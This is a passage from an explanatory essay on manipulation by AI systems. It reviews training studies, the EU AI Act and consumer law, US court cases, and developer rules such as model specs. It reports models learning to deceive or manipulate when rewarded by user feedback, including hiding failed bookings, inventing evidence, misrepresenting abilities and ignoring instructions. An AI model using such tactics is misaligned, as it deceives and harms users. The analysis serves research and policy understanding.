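They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was best in every setting. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained. It then gave the kind of replies that GPT-4o-mini would reject. These replies broke the rule, and a developer might catch many of them by using GPT-4o-mini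 to check the trained model's replies as well as its training data.

In the booking conversations, however, the model learned to talk users out of booking once the filter stopped it from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It asked, for example, whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. If the rule banned only false claims about bookings, that question would obey it, even though it steers the user away from finding out that the booking failed. On most means-based accounts that is manipulation, so the ban would be incomplete.

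The judge had a broader rule. The researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking tool's responses and that hiding an error from users was an example of deception. Under that rule, the weather question is a violation that the judge missed and a better judge might have caught. But nobody could apply the broader rule by reading the reply alone, because the reply doesn't mention the error that makes it a violation.

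### What real users reward

The simulated users had instructions that led them to reward harmful replies, and Williams and colleagues claimed only that some real users might do the same. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that they do. The study covered more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. Automated classifiers applied an effect-based standard, flagging conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

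Ratings were well below average when the assistant seemed to have actually led users to act against their own values, and these users often said they regretted what they had done. But ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Training on such ratings would therefore tend to discourage influence that people regret and reward influence they don't notice.

Ordinary training may not have this effect. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use during training to score replies by how much people would prefer them. Choosing the highest-scoring replies to 360 invented prompts neither reduced nor greatly increased the share that the researchers considered distorting. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares three open models at successive stages of training and traces sycophancy mainly to the early stages, when a model learns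 from ordinary text and example answers, before preference training. The model that Williams and colleagues used was already quite sycophantic about politics when they started.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on reactions from real users of Meta's chatbot, who can leave a heart on a reply. The researchers trained one model to predict hearts and used its predictions as part of the reward for another, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than the version with none, though only about one in 800 of its replies got a heart. Its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent, and its safety score also fell.

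This version was also more cheerful, and it said "bye" in 2.8 per cent of its replies, up from 0.7 per cent, sometimes when nobody was leaving. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so goodbyes tended to earn hearts. Nobody labelled the replies for manipulation, so we can't tell from the study whether the model manipulated anyone. But needless goodbyes aren't on the usual lists of manipulative cues, and they are the opposite of what the companion chatbots did when De Freitas and his co-authors tried to leave. Systems learn different tactics from different rewards, so a list that suits one reward may miss the tactics that another encourages.

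### Instructions to stay truthful

A developer can also tell a model to be truthful. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidate biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The sources were real, and the prompts told the models to stay faithful to them. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred and, in one version, on the audience's stated reasons as well.

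Another language model, GPT-4o, labelled the messages. It counted a sales pitch as misleading if it seemed to involve an unfair or deceptive practice, a test taken from US consumer law. In speeches and posts, it looked for figures that weren't in the source. The table shows results for the version that also learned from the audience's reasons. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

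| | Gain (points) | Misleading before (%) | Misleading after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales: Llama | 5.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections: Llama | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media: Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media: Llama | 2.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Success and misleading content usually rose together, but not always. Llama's posts won more often but contained fewer invented figures, and Qwen's pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales. The paper's abstract makes the pattern look more dramatic. Its figure of 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, and it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in campaign disinformation. El and Zou repeated the work with an audience described only by traits such as age and income. Misrepresentation in sales rose again,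 but invented figures in campaign speeches didn't rise on average.

Thirty-eight real people also compared sales pitches, and they preferred the trained Llama model's pitches 56 per cent of the time. Misrepresentation can't explain much of that advantage if its rate rose only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. The misrepresentation label must not have covered most of what the model learned about selling, and some of what it learned may have been honest.

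Most of the misleading messages broke the instruction. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone, and one post raised a death toll from 78 to 80. Nothing in the reward discouraged such claims, though El and Zou point out that real users might recognise them as misleading and penalise them. Populist language doesn't necessarily break the instruction, because a speech can warn of an "assault on our Constitution" and still be faithful to the candidate's biography. The share of speeches with populist language rose from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama. Some of these speeches may have obeyed the instruction and still been manipulative, but the label covers phrases as ordinary as "fight for the people", so we can't use it to count them.

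Instructions can also fail when nobody has trained the model to succeed at the task. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) reports that some sales agents tested with simulated customers offered unauthorized discounts despite explicit instructions. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), Ying and colleagues found that agents that competed for contracts and could rewrite their own instructions came to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so.

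### Penalties for banned strategies

Systems seem to follow rules more reliably when breaking them reduces their reward. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to act as the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A larger language model played a juror who initially put the chance of conviction at 10 per cent, and the reward depended on how far that figure rose over three rounds of argument. The larger model also labelled the prosecutor's tactics using a list of 42 persuasion strategies. The researchers counted 11 of these as misaligned, including invented evidence, threats and pressure to change one's belief. They therefore judged misalignment by the means used, and they didn't test their standard on real people.

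When the researchers rewarded only the change in the juror's belief, the number of invented claims per case rose from about one to more than six. Describing the banned strategies in the prompt initially cut their use by 6 per cent in one model and 14 per cent in the other, but the benefit faded during training. The models used the banned strategies even though their written reasoning correctly identified them as off limits.

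Penalties worked much better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each banned strategy, and after 200 training steps the models used 55 to 57 per cent fewer of them. The reduction was 60 to 72 per cent when the models had first learned from a stronger model's clean examples. The models still became more persuasive, but by much less than without the penalty. Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, while false and distorted evidence was harder to remove.

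Training models to recognise invented evidence didn't have the same effect. They became almost perfect at recognising it, but used banned strategies about as often as models without this training. Without the training, models became worse at recognising their own inventions as they learned to persuade. On Mills's account, a model that doesn't know its evidence is false isn't manipulating the juror. A rule against invented evidence applies whether or not the model knows, which is an advantage if a developer can check the evidence but can't tell what the model believes.

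The same judge labelled the messages in training and in the final test, so the models may partly have learned what it misses. Wei and colleagues also classed anchoring as acceptable, although it works by letting a first figure or claim set the standard for later judgements. Anchoring was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, and its deliberate use would be manipulation under several means-based accounts. If those accounts are right, a model could commit no violations of the 11 banned strategies and still manipulate the juror, and the penalties might push it toward anchoring. Testing this would require examining the arguments that the rule permits, preferably with human jurors, because Akbulut and colleagues found that a model may use more manipulative wording with simulated people.

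Developers could instead reward a system for leaving people with accurate beliefs. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a measure of belief misalignment, or how far a conversation leaves the listener's beliefs from the truth. It matched human judgements of deception better than the other measures in the study, and training on it substantially reduced deception. Such a measure could detect the question about the weather in New York, which contains no false statement but keeps the user from learning that the booking failed. It would miss a guilt trip that changes someone's actions but not their factual beliefs, though a ban on appeals to guilt might prevent it.

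## Tests adopted by lawmakers and AI developers

Lawmakers and AI developers have to decide real cases without an agreed definition of manipulation. Their rules show which tests people choose when a decision can lead to a fine, a cancelled contract or a delayed product. But a workable rule needn't be a correct definition. Most countries let people vote at eighteen, though being eighteen isn't the same as being mature. Age is easy to prove, whereas officials who judged each voter's maturity would make mistakes and might favour their own supporters. Similarly, a rule on manipulation might mention harm because harm is a good reason to fine someone, or false deadlines because a court can check them, even if neither is what makes an influence manipulative.

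### The conditions in the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must thereby cause people to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

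The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, break this into four conditions:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
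4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

All four conditions must hold, and the technique must plausibly cause the harm through the distorted behaviour. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this causal link as a fifth condition and calls the overall threshold high. The guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

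### Technique

The Act doesn't define any of the three kinds of technique. The European Commission gives examples of subliminal ones, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice. It describes "purposefully manipulative" techniques as those designed, or objectively aiming, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The ban also covers influence that people are aware of but can't resist, so a guilt trip could count.

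The Commission doesn't require that any person intend to manipulate, though the word "purposefully" suggests an influencer-based test. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because the people who rate its replies approve of those that use them. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to encourage gullible users' harmful wishes, could therefore meet the "purposefully" condition even if its developer didn't want it to manipulate anyone.

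Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against reasonably likely harms. The Commission treats a chatbot's accidental false statements in much the same way. Two companies whose systems send the same messages could therefore get different verdicts if only one took precautions. That makes more sense in a rule about whom to fine than in a definition of manipulation, because fines give companies a reason to take precautions.

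### Objective or effect

Under the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI, distorting people's behaviour can be either the objective or the effect. The objective can belong to the company that built the system, the company that uses it, or the system itself. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and only systems intended to modify behaviour. Amendments from the European Parliament broadened the means to include manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the final text also covers unintended effects.

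In one of the European Commission's examples, a company offers a chatbot to help people stay healthy. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water, and it is foreseeable that some of them will have heart attacks. If the company failed to take suitable precautions, the ban applies even though the company meant well.

Authorities can act before harm such as heart attacks occurs, if scientific knowledge and the available information about the system's real-life influence indicate that it is likely. Experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues could therefore be relevant evidence, and a developer who had only checked messages for banned phrases might have little evidence to rebut them.

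The Act is less clear about an attempt that fails completely. The words "thereby causing them to take a decision" could mean that somebody must have taken one. They could also describe the system's objective, in which case a dangerous attempt might violate the Act even if every user saw through it. The Commission's emphasis on likely effects fits the second reading better.

### An impaired decision

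The European Commission says a person needs to understand the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect her behaviour to make an informed decision. Few people who chat with an AI system understand all of that, but the ban doesn't apply just because someone is badly informed. The technique has to substantially reduce the person's ability to decide and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made.

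Like anyone who defines manipulation by distorted choice, the authorities therefore need a baseline. They normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, but if the manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider a particular individual instead. This exception matters for someone like Cave's theatregoer, who has a buried compulsion to check the stove. A remark about stoves wouldn't impair the average person's decision, but a system that knew of her compulsion could use the remark to impair hers.

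*Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a 2023 paper on the draft law, proposed a stricter definition of an informed decision, requiring comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and the absence of manipulation. The last requirement makes the test for manipulation circular. The draft law used impaired decisions to identify the manipulation it banned, but under this definition we would have to know whether someone was manipulated before we could tell whether her decision was informed.

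*Strengthening the EU AI Act* also warned that a law about behaviour could miss systems that change what people want, since a system might alter someone's preferences now and affect their behaviour only much later. The final Act still refers to behaviour. The Commission's guidelines narrow the gap by mentioning effects on opinions and beliefs, but a changed preference would still have to lead, or be likely to lead, to a harmful decision.

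### Significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, but it has to be significant, so bruises usually wouldn't be enough. The European Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts.

The person harmed needn't be the person manipulated. If a chatbot manipulates a man into attacking his neighbour, the neighbour's injuries count as harm. This is a good reason to ban the chatbot, but it fits badly with the idea that harm makes influence manipulative. Under the harm definition that philosophers discuss, manipulation makes its target worse off, but this man might go unpunished and feel better for having attacked his neighbour.

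The Commission also describes manipulation that the Act permits. A therapeutic chatbot might use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. They may feel some discomfort, but the techniques benefit their health, so the ban doesn't apply. The ban also doesn't apply to security training in which an AI system sends employees fake scam messages that exploit their biases, even though the Commission says that such training may use purposefully manipulative techniques. This description implies that the Commission doesn't include harm in its meaning of manipulation.

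Now suppose that a companion app, rather than Irving, talks to Tonya about loneliness. The app has learned that users who stay at home keep paying, so it steers her back to her fear of being alone until she turns down the job. This could well count as a manipulative technique, and she might show that she would otherwise have taken the job. The case would then depend on whether the harm was significant. Losing a career might be, especially if the app had the same effect on thousands of users. If the app had used the same tactic to make her skip a weekend away, the ban almost certainly wouldn't apply, but the tactic would be just as manipulative.

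A companion provision, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require an appreciable impairment of the ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that such people may already be less able to make these decisions. Lawmakers replaced part of the test with facts about the target, which nobody could learn from the system's messages alone.

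### Does the Act define manipulation by its outcome?

Akbulut and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers who measured cues and effects separately, read the EU AI Act as defining manipulation mainly by outcome. Their reading is understandable, because most of Article 5(1)(a) describes what happens to people. A regulator would probably have to spend much of its effort proving a distorted decision and significant harm.

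But the Act's ban doesn't cover harm caused without a prohibited technique. If a medical chatbot gives honest and careful advice and the patient dies of a rare reaction, the ban doesn't apply. The European Commission also says that the provision's primary focus is "the nature of the techniques", and it gives examples of harmless manipulation, which suggests that an influence can be manipulative without causing harm. The Act is best read as identifying manipulation by its technique and banning it only when the harm makes it serious enough to prohibit.

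The technique condition still can't be applied by looking only at the messages, because the Commission identifies manipulative techniques partly by whether they undermine autonomy, and that depends on the people who receive them. Akbulut and colleagues are therefore right that effects matter at every stage, if "effects" includes changes in how a person deliberates. But they would be wrong to say that harm or a changed choice makes something manipulation under the Act.

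The Commission also considers consent when classifying cases. It says that a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques "is not manipulative" if it is open about them and users freely agree. Sunstein would presumably disagree, since he thinks that if an alcoholic asks his wife to manipulate him, her doing so is justified but is still manipulation. This difference matters little to a regulator, because the app is lawful either way.

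### Bans on outputs added in 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation adopted in July, amended Article 5 but left point (a) as it was. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Latvijas Banka's *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, the new bans apply from 2 December 2026 and the Commission's 2025 guidelines don't cover them. (These bans also use the word "manipulates", but only in the sense of altering an image or recording.)

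The new bans are much closer to output rules. Authorities don't have to show that anyone made a distorted decision or that significant harm followed in the particular case. Legislators thought this kind of material harmful enough to ban without asking about its effects each time. The European Union cites the lasting psychological damage that such images can do.

Even here, the output alone doesn't always show whether the law was broken. An intimate image made with a person's consent can look exactly like one made without it. A company that didn't intend its system to produce such material is liable only if the result was reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and the company lacked adequate safeguards. Still, an inspector can learn far more from these images than from a sentence such as "Your mother will be all alone at Christmas". That may be why the legislators banned kinds of image but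 have never tried to list manipulative sentences.

### A general test and a blacklist

European consumer law contains both a general test and a list of specific tactics. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is unfair if it is contrary to professional diligence and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to. A trader distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and so causing a decision she wouldn't otherwise have taken. The AI Act uses nearly the same words. The directive doesn't require significant harm, so a practice can be unlawful even if the consumer only buys a cheap pair of headphones because of it.

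The general test doesn't require proof that anybody's behaviour changed. The European Commission explains that a practice need only be capable of affecting the average consumer's decision, and that even accurate information can mislead if the trader presents it in a distorting way. The average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant, but the Court of Justice held in 2024 that such a person may still have cognitive biases. Courts must judge how a typical person would react, which is open to argument, but they need not count how many people were misled.

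An annex to the directive originally listed 31 practices as unfair in all circumstances. One is falsely stating that a product will be available only for a very limited time, in order to get an immediate decision. Another is explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. The second is banned even when the statement is true, presumably because it still puts unfair pressure on consumers.

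A court that finds a listed practice doesn't need evidence about the average consumer. Traders benefit too, because they can check their advertisements against the list before publishing them. Without the list, an honest trader might have to guess how a judge will picture the average consumer, and a dishonest one could prolong a case by hiring experts to dispute that picture.

The drawback is that the list applies regardless of circumstances. A regular customer might want to know that her favourite bookshop will close unless people buy more books, and might be glad to help, but the owner would still be wise not to tell her in those terms. In *Purely Creative* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a trader breaks the list's rule on prizes if consumers have to bear even a trivial cost to claim one, such as a stamp, even if the prize is worth far more.

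The list also omits many unfair practices. For example, a salesman could avoid mentioning his job and instead sigh and say how disappointed his children will be. The general test might cover this, so the directive doesn't rely on the list alone. The general test can't help the bookshop owner, though, because a listed practice is unfair even if it wouldn't distort anyone's decision. In the earlier terms, the list is neither sound nor complete as a stand-in for the general test, because it omits some unfair practices and prohibits some innocent ones.

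A ban on listed practices may be acceptable when honest traders lose little by avoiding them. A shop can easily do without false deadlines, but a ban on every appeal to fear would burden honest speakers much more.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would re-enact the directive's substance as a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty fairly specific obligations. A 2024 review had found that EU consumer law was still sound in principle but was becoming less effective against dark patterns, addictive design and personalisation. The proposal isn't law, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments have taken a position on it.

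Dark patterns are design tricks that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. The European Commission's proposal would ban them, including false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). This description refers to people's decisions, but checking a claim about stock only requires comparing the website with the warehouse. The Commission is again combining a general idea of distorted choice with specific tactics that are easier to check.

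A fixed list becomes outdated as traders find new tactics, and changing a directive takes years. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the new regulation would rely on delegated acts, detailed rules that the Commission can adopt without passing a whole new law. Depending on their scope, these acts could speed up the response to a new tactic, but only after somebody had noticed it. A sales system that learns from each conversation could change its tactics much faster, and Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect people well against AI agents.

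### American cases about results, means and aims

American courts have no general law against manipulation, but they deal with it under other names. The legal scholar Eric Posner discusses several examples in *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation* (2015), including three cases that were decided on quite different facts.

In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth for his wife. Fine print on the back of the purchase form limited the warranty to replacing defective parts. Ten days after delivery, the steering failed and she was injured. The Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to let the manufacturer and the dealer rely on the fine print. It considered how the form hid the clause, and it noted that buyers couldn't get better terms elsewhere because the big manufacturers all used the same warranty. But the decision rested mainly on the clause's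 effect, which was to leave ordinary buyers to bear the cost of injuries from a defective car. Buyers would have had no reason to object to a clause in equally small print that gave them an extra year of free repairs.

The decision in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966) depended on the means of influence. Donald Odorizzi, a California teacher, had just been arrested on charges of homosexual activity and had gone about forty hours without sleep when the superintendent and his principal came to his apartment. They said they were trying to help him, that he had no time to see a lawyer, and that if he didn't resign at once they would dismiss him and publicise the case. He resigned. After the charges were dismissed, he asked for his job back. A lower court threw out his claim, but the appeal court held that he could pursue it on the ground of undue influence.

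The court's signs of "overpersuasion" include discussing the matter at an unusual time or place, demanding an immediate decision, stressing the dangers of delay, using several persuaders against one person, and telling that person there is no time to get advice. No single sign was decisive, but several together might show that the pressure was excessive. The court also considered the target's condition, since a rested man with a lawyer beside him might have withstood the same speech. Odorizzi didn't have to prove that resigning was a worse choice than staying and facing dismissal.

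The outcome of *Market Street Associates v. Frey* depended on what one man was thinking. A company leased property from a pension trust. An old clause in the lease let the company ask the trust to finance improvements, and buy the property at a set price if financing negotiations failed. The company asked for financing without mentioning the clause. The trust, which had apparently forgotten the clause, refused, and the company then claimed the right to buy at what seems to have been a bargain price.

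In 1991 a federal appeals court sent the case to trial to find out whether the company's representative had set out to trick the trust. Judge Richard Posner wrote that a company may profit from knowing the market better than the other side does, but may not deliberately take advantage of the other side's oversight about its rights under their contract. If the representative had assumed that the trust knew its own lease, his letters would have been ordinary business. The trial judge found that he had meant to trick the trust, and the company lost. As in Gorin's cases, the same letters could be honest or dishonest depending on his aim.

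Courts can examine a person's state of mind because they hear few cases and can question witnesses under oath. A developer whose system sends millions of messages a day couldn't investigate each one that way, and the system has no state of mind that it could reliably report.

Eric Posner also points out that fraud without harm gets no remedy. Suppose a dealer invents a rival buyer to hurry someone into buying a car, but the car suits her and the price is fair. A court can have good reason to award her nothing, because damages exist to make up for losses and she has none. The dealer still lied to her, and he may still have manipulated her. In many American courts, a person tricked into a contract by a lie can also cancel it without proving that it left her worse off.

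### The EU Code of Practice

The EU published its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to assess and limit four specified risks from the most advanced models, including harmful manipulation. The Code describes this as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on large populations or important decision-makers.

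The Code's description combines an aim, an effect and several means. The effect matters most because the means include persuasion, which needn't be manipulative. Without the word "distortion", the description would also cover a model that convinced millions of people of something true by giving them good evidence. The Code doesn't explain in detail how to tell a distorted belief from one that has simply changed. But its purpose is to tell companies which large-scale danger to study, not to define manipulation in a single conversation. Companies can begin measuring a model's influence on beliefs before anyone has settled exactly which influence is manipulative.

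### Developers' written rules

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models. A model reaches the threshold if its manipulative capabilities are enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, so that severe harm can reasonably be expected. This threshold is based on effects. Reaching it triggers safety measures, but it does not determine whether a particular reply is manipulative.

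The threshold uses the word "manipulative" without explaining it, so it can't be a complete definition. Akbulut and colleagues, at the same company, define manipulation by what it does to a person's capacity to reason, whether or not the person is harmed. The threshold and this definition are compatible, because a company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release can reasonably ignore the small and unsuccessful cases that a researcher's definition of manipulation needs to cover.

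OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The 2025 text most directly restricts a model's aims, since the model must never steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". It lists psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of steering people. The rule gives no definition of manipulation, so anyone applying it must already be able to recognise manipulation.

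The words "of its own" also limit what this rule covers. In the experiment by Giannouris and colleagues, models slanted their summaries to suit an institution's aim, which wasn't their own agenda in any ordinary sense. The Model Spec has separate honesty rules that may cover some of this. Its rule on politics allows persuasive material for a general audience but not material aimed at manipulating the views of a particular person or demographic group. The same speech could therefore be acceptable or not depending on its intended audience, so a judge couldn't apply the rule from the speech alone.

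Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closest to a means-based account. It says Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, and not by techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". Like Noggle's account, this allows a frightening description of a real danger. The constitution also tells Claude not to manipulate users against their interests when a business asks it to, such as by false urgency or threats. That rule refers to effects as well as means, perhaps because businesses can legitimately give Claude many other aims.

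Anthropic doesn't present any of this as a definition. Its constitution acknowledges that it can be ethically complicated to say which influences are manipulative, and asks Claude to use judgment. It offers the rule of thumb that it is a warning sign of manipulation if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence her, or expects that she would be upset to find out. This rule would flag the friend in Trust Me, who wouldn't want anyone to read the journal. Mike, who makes his daughter Janice feel so guilty that she cancels her trip to New York, might be quite comfortable explaining himself, since he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty. The rule would then flag him only if he expected Janice to be upset, and someone that sure of being right may not expect it.
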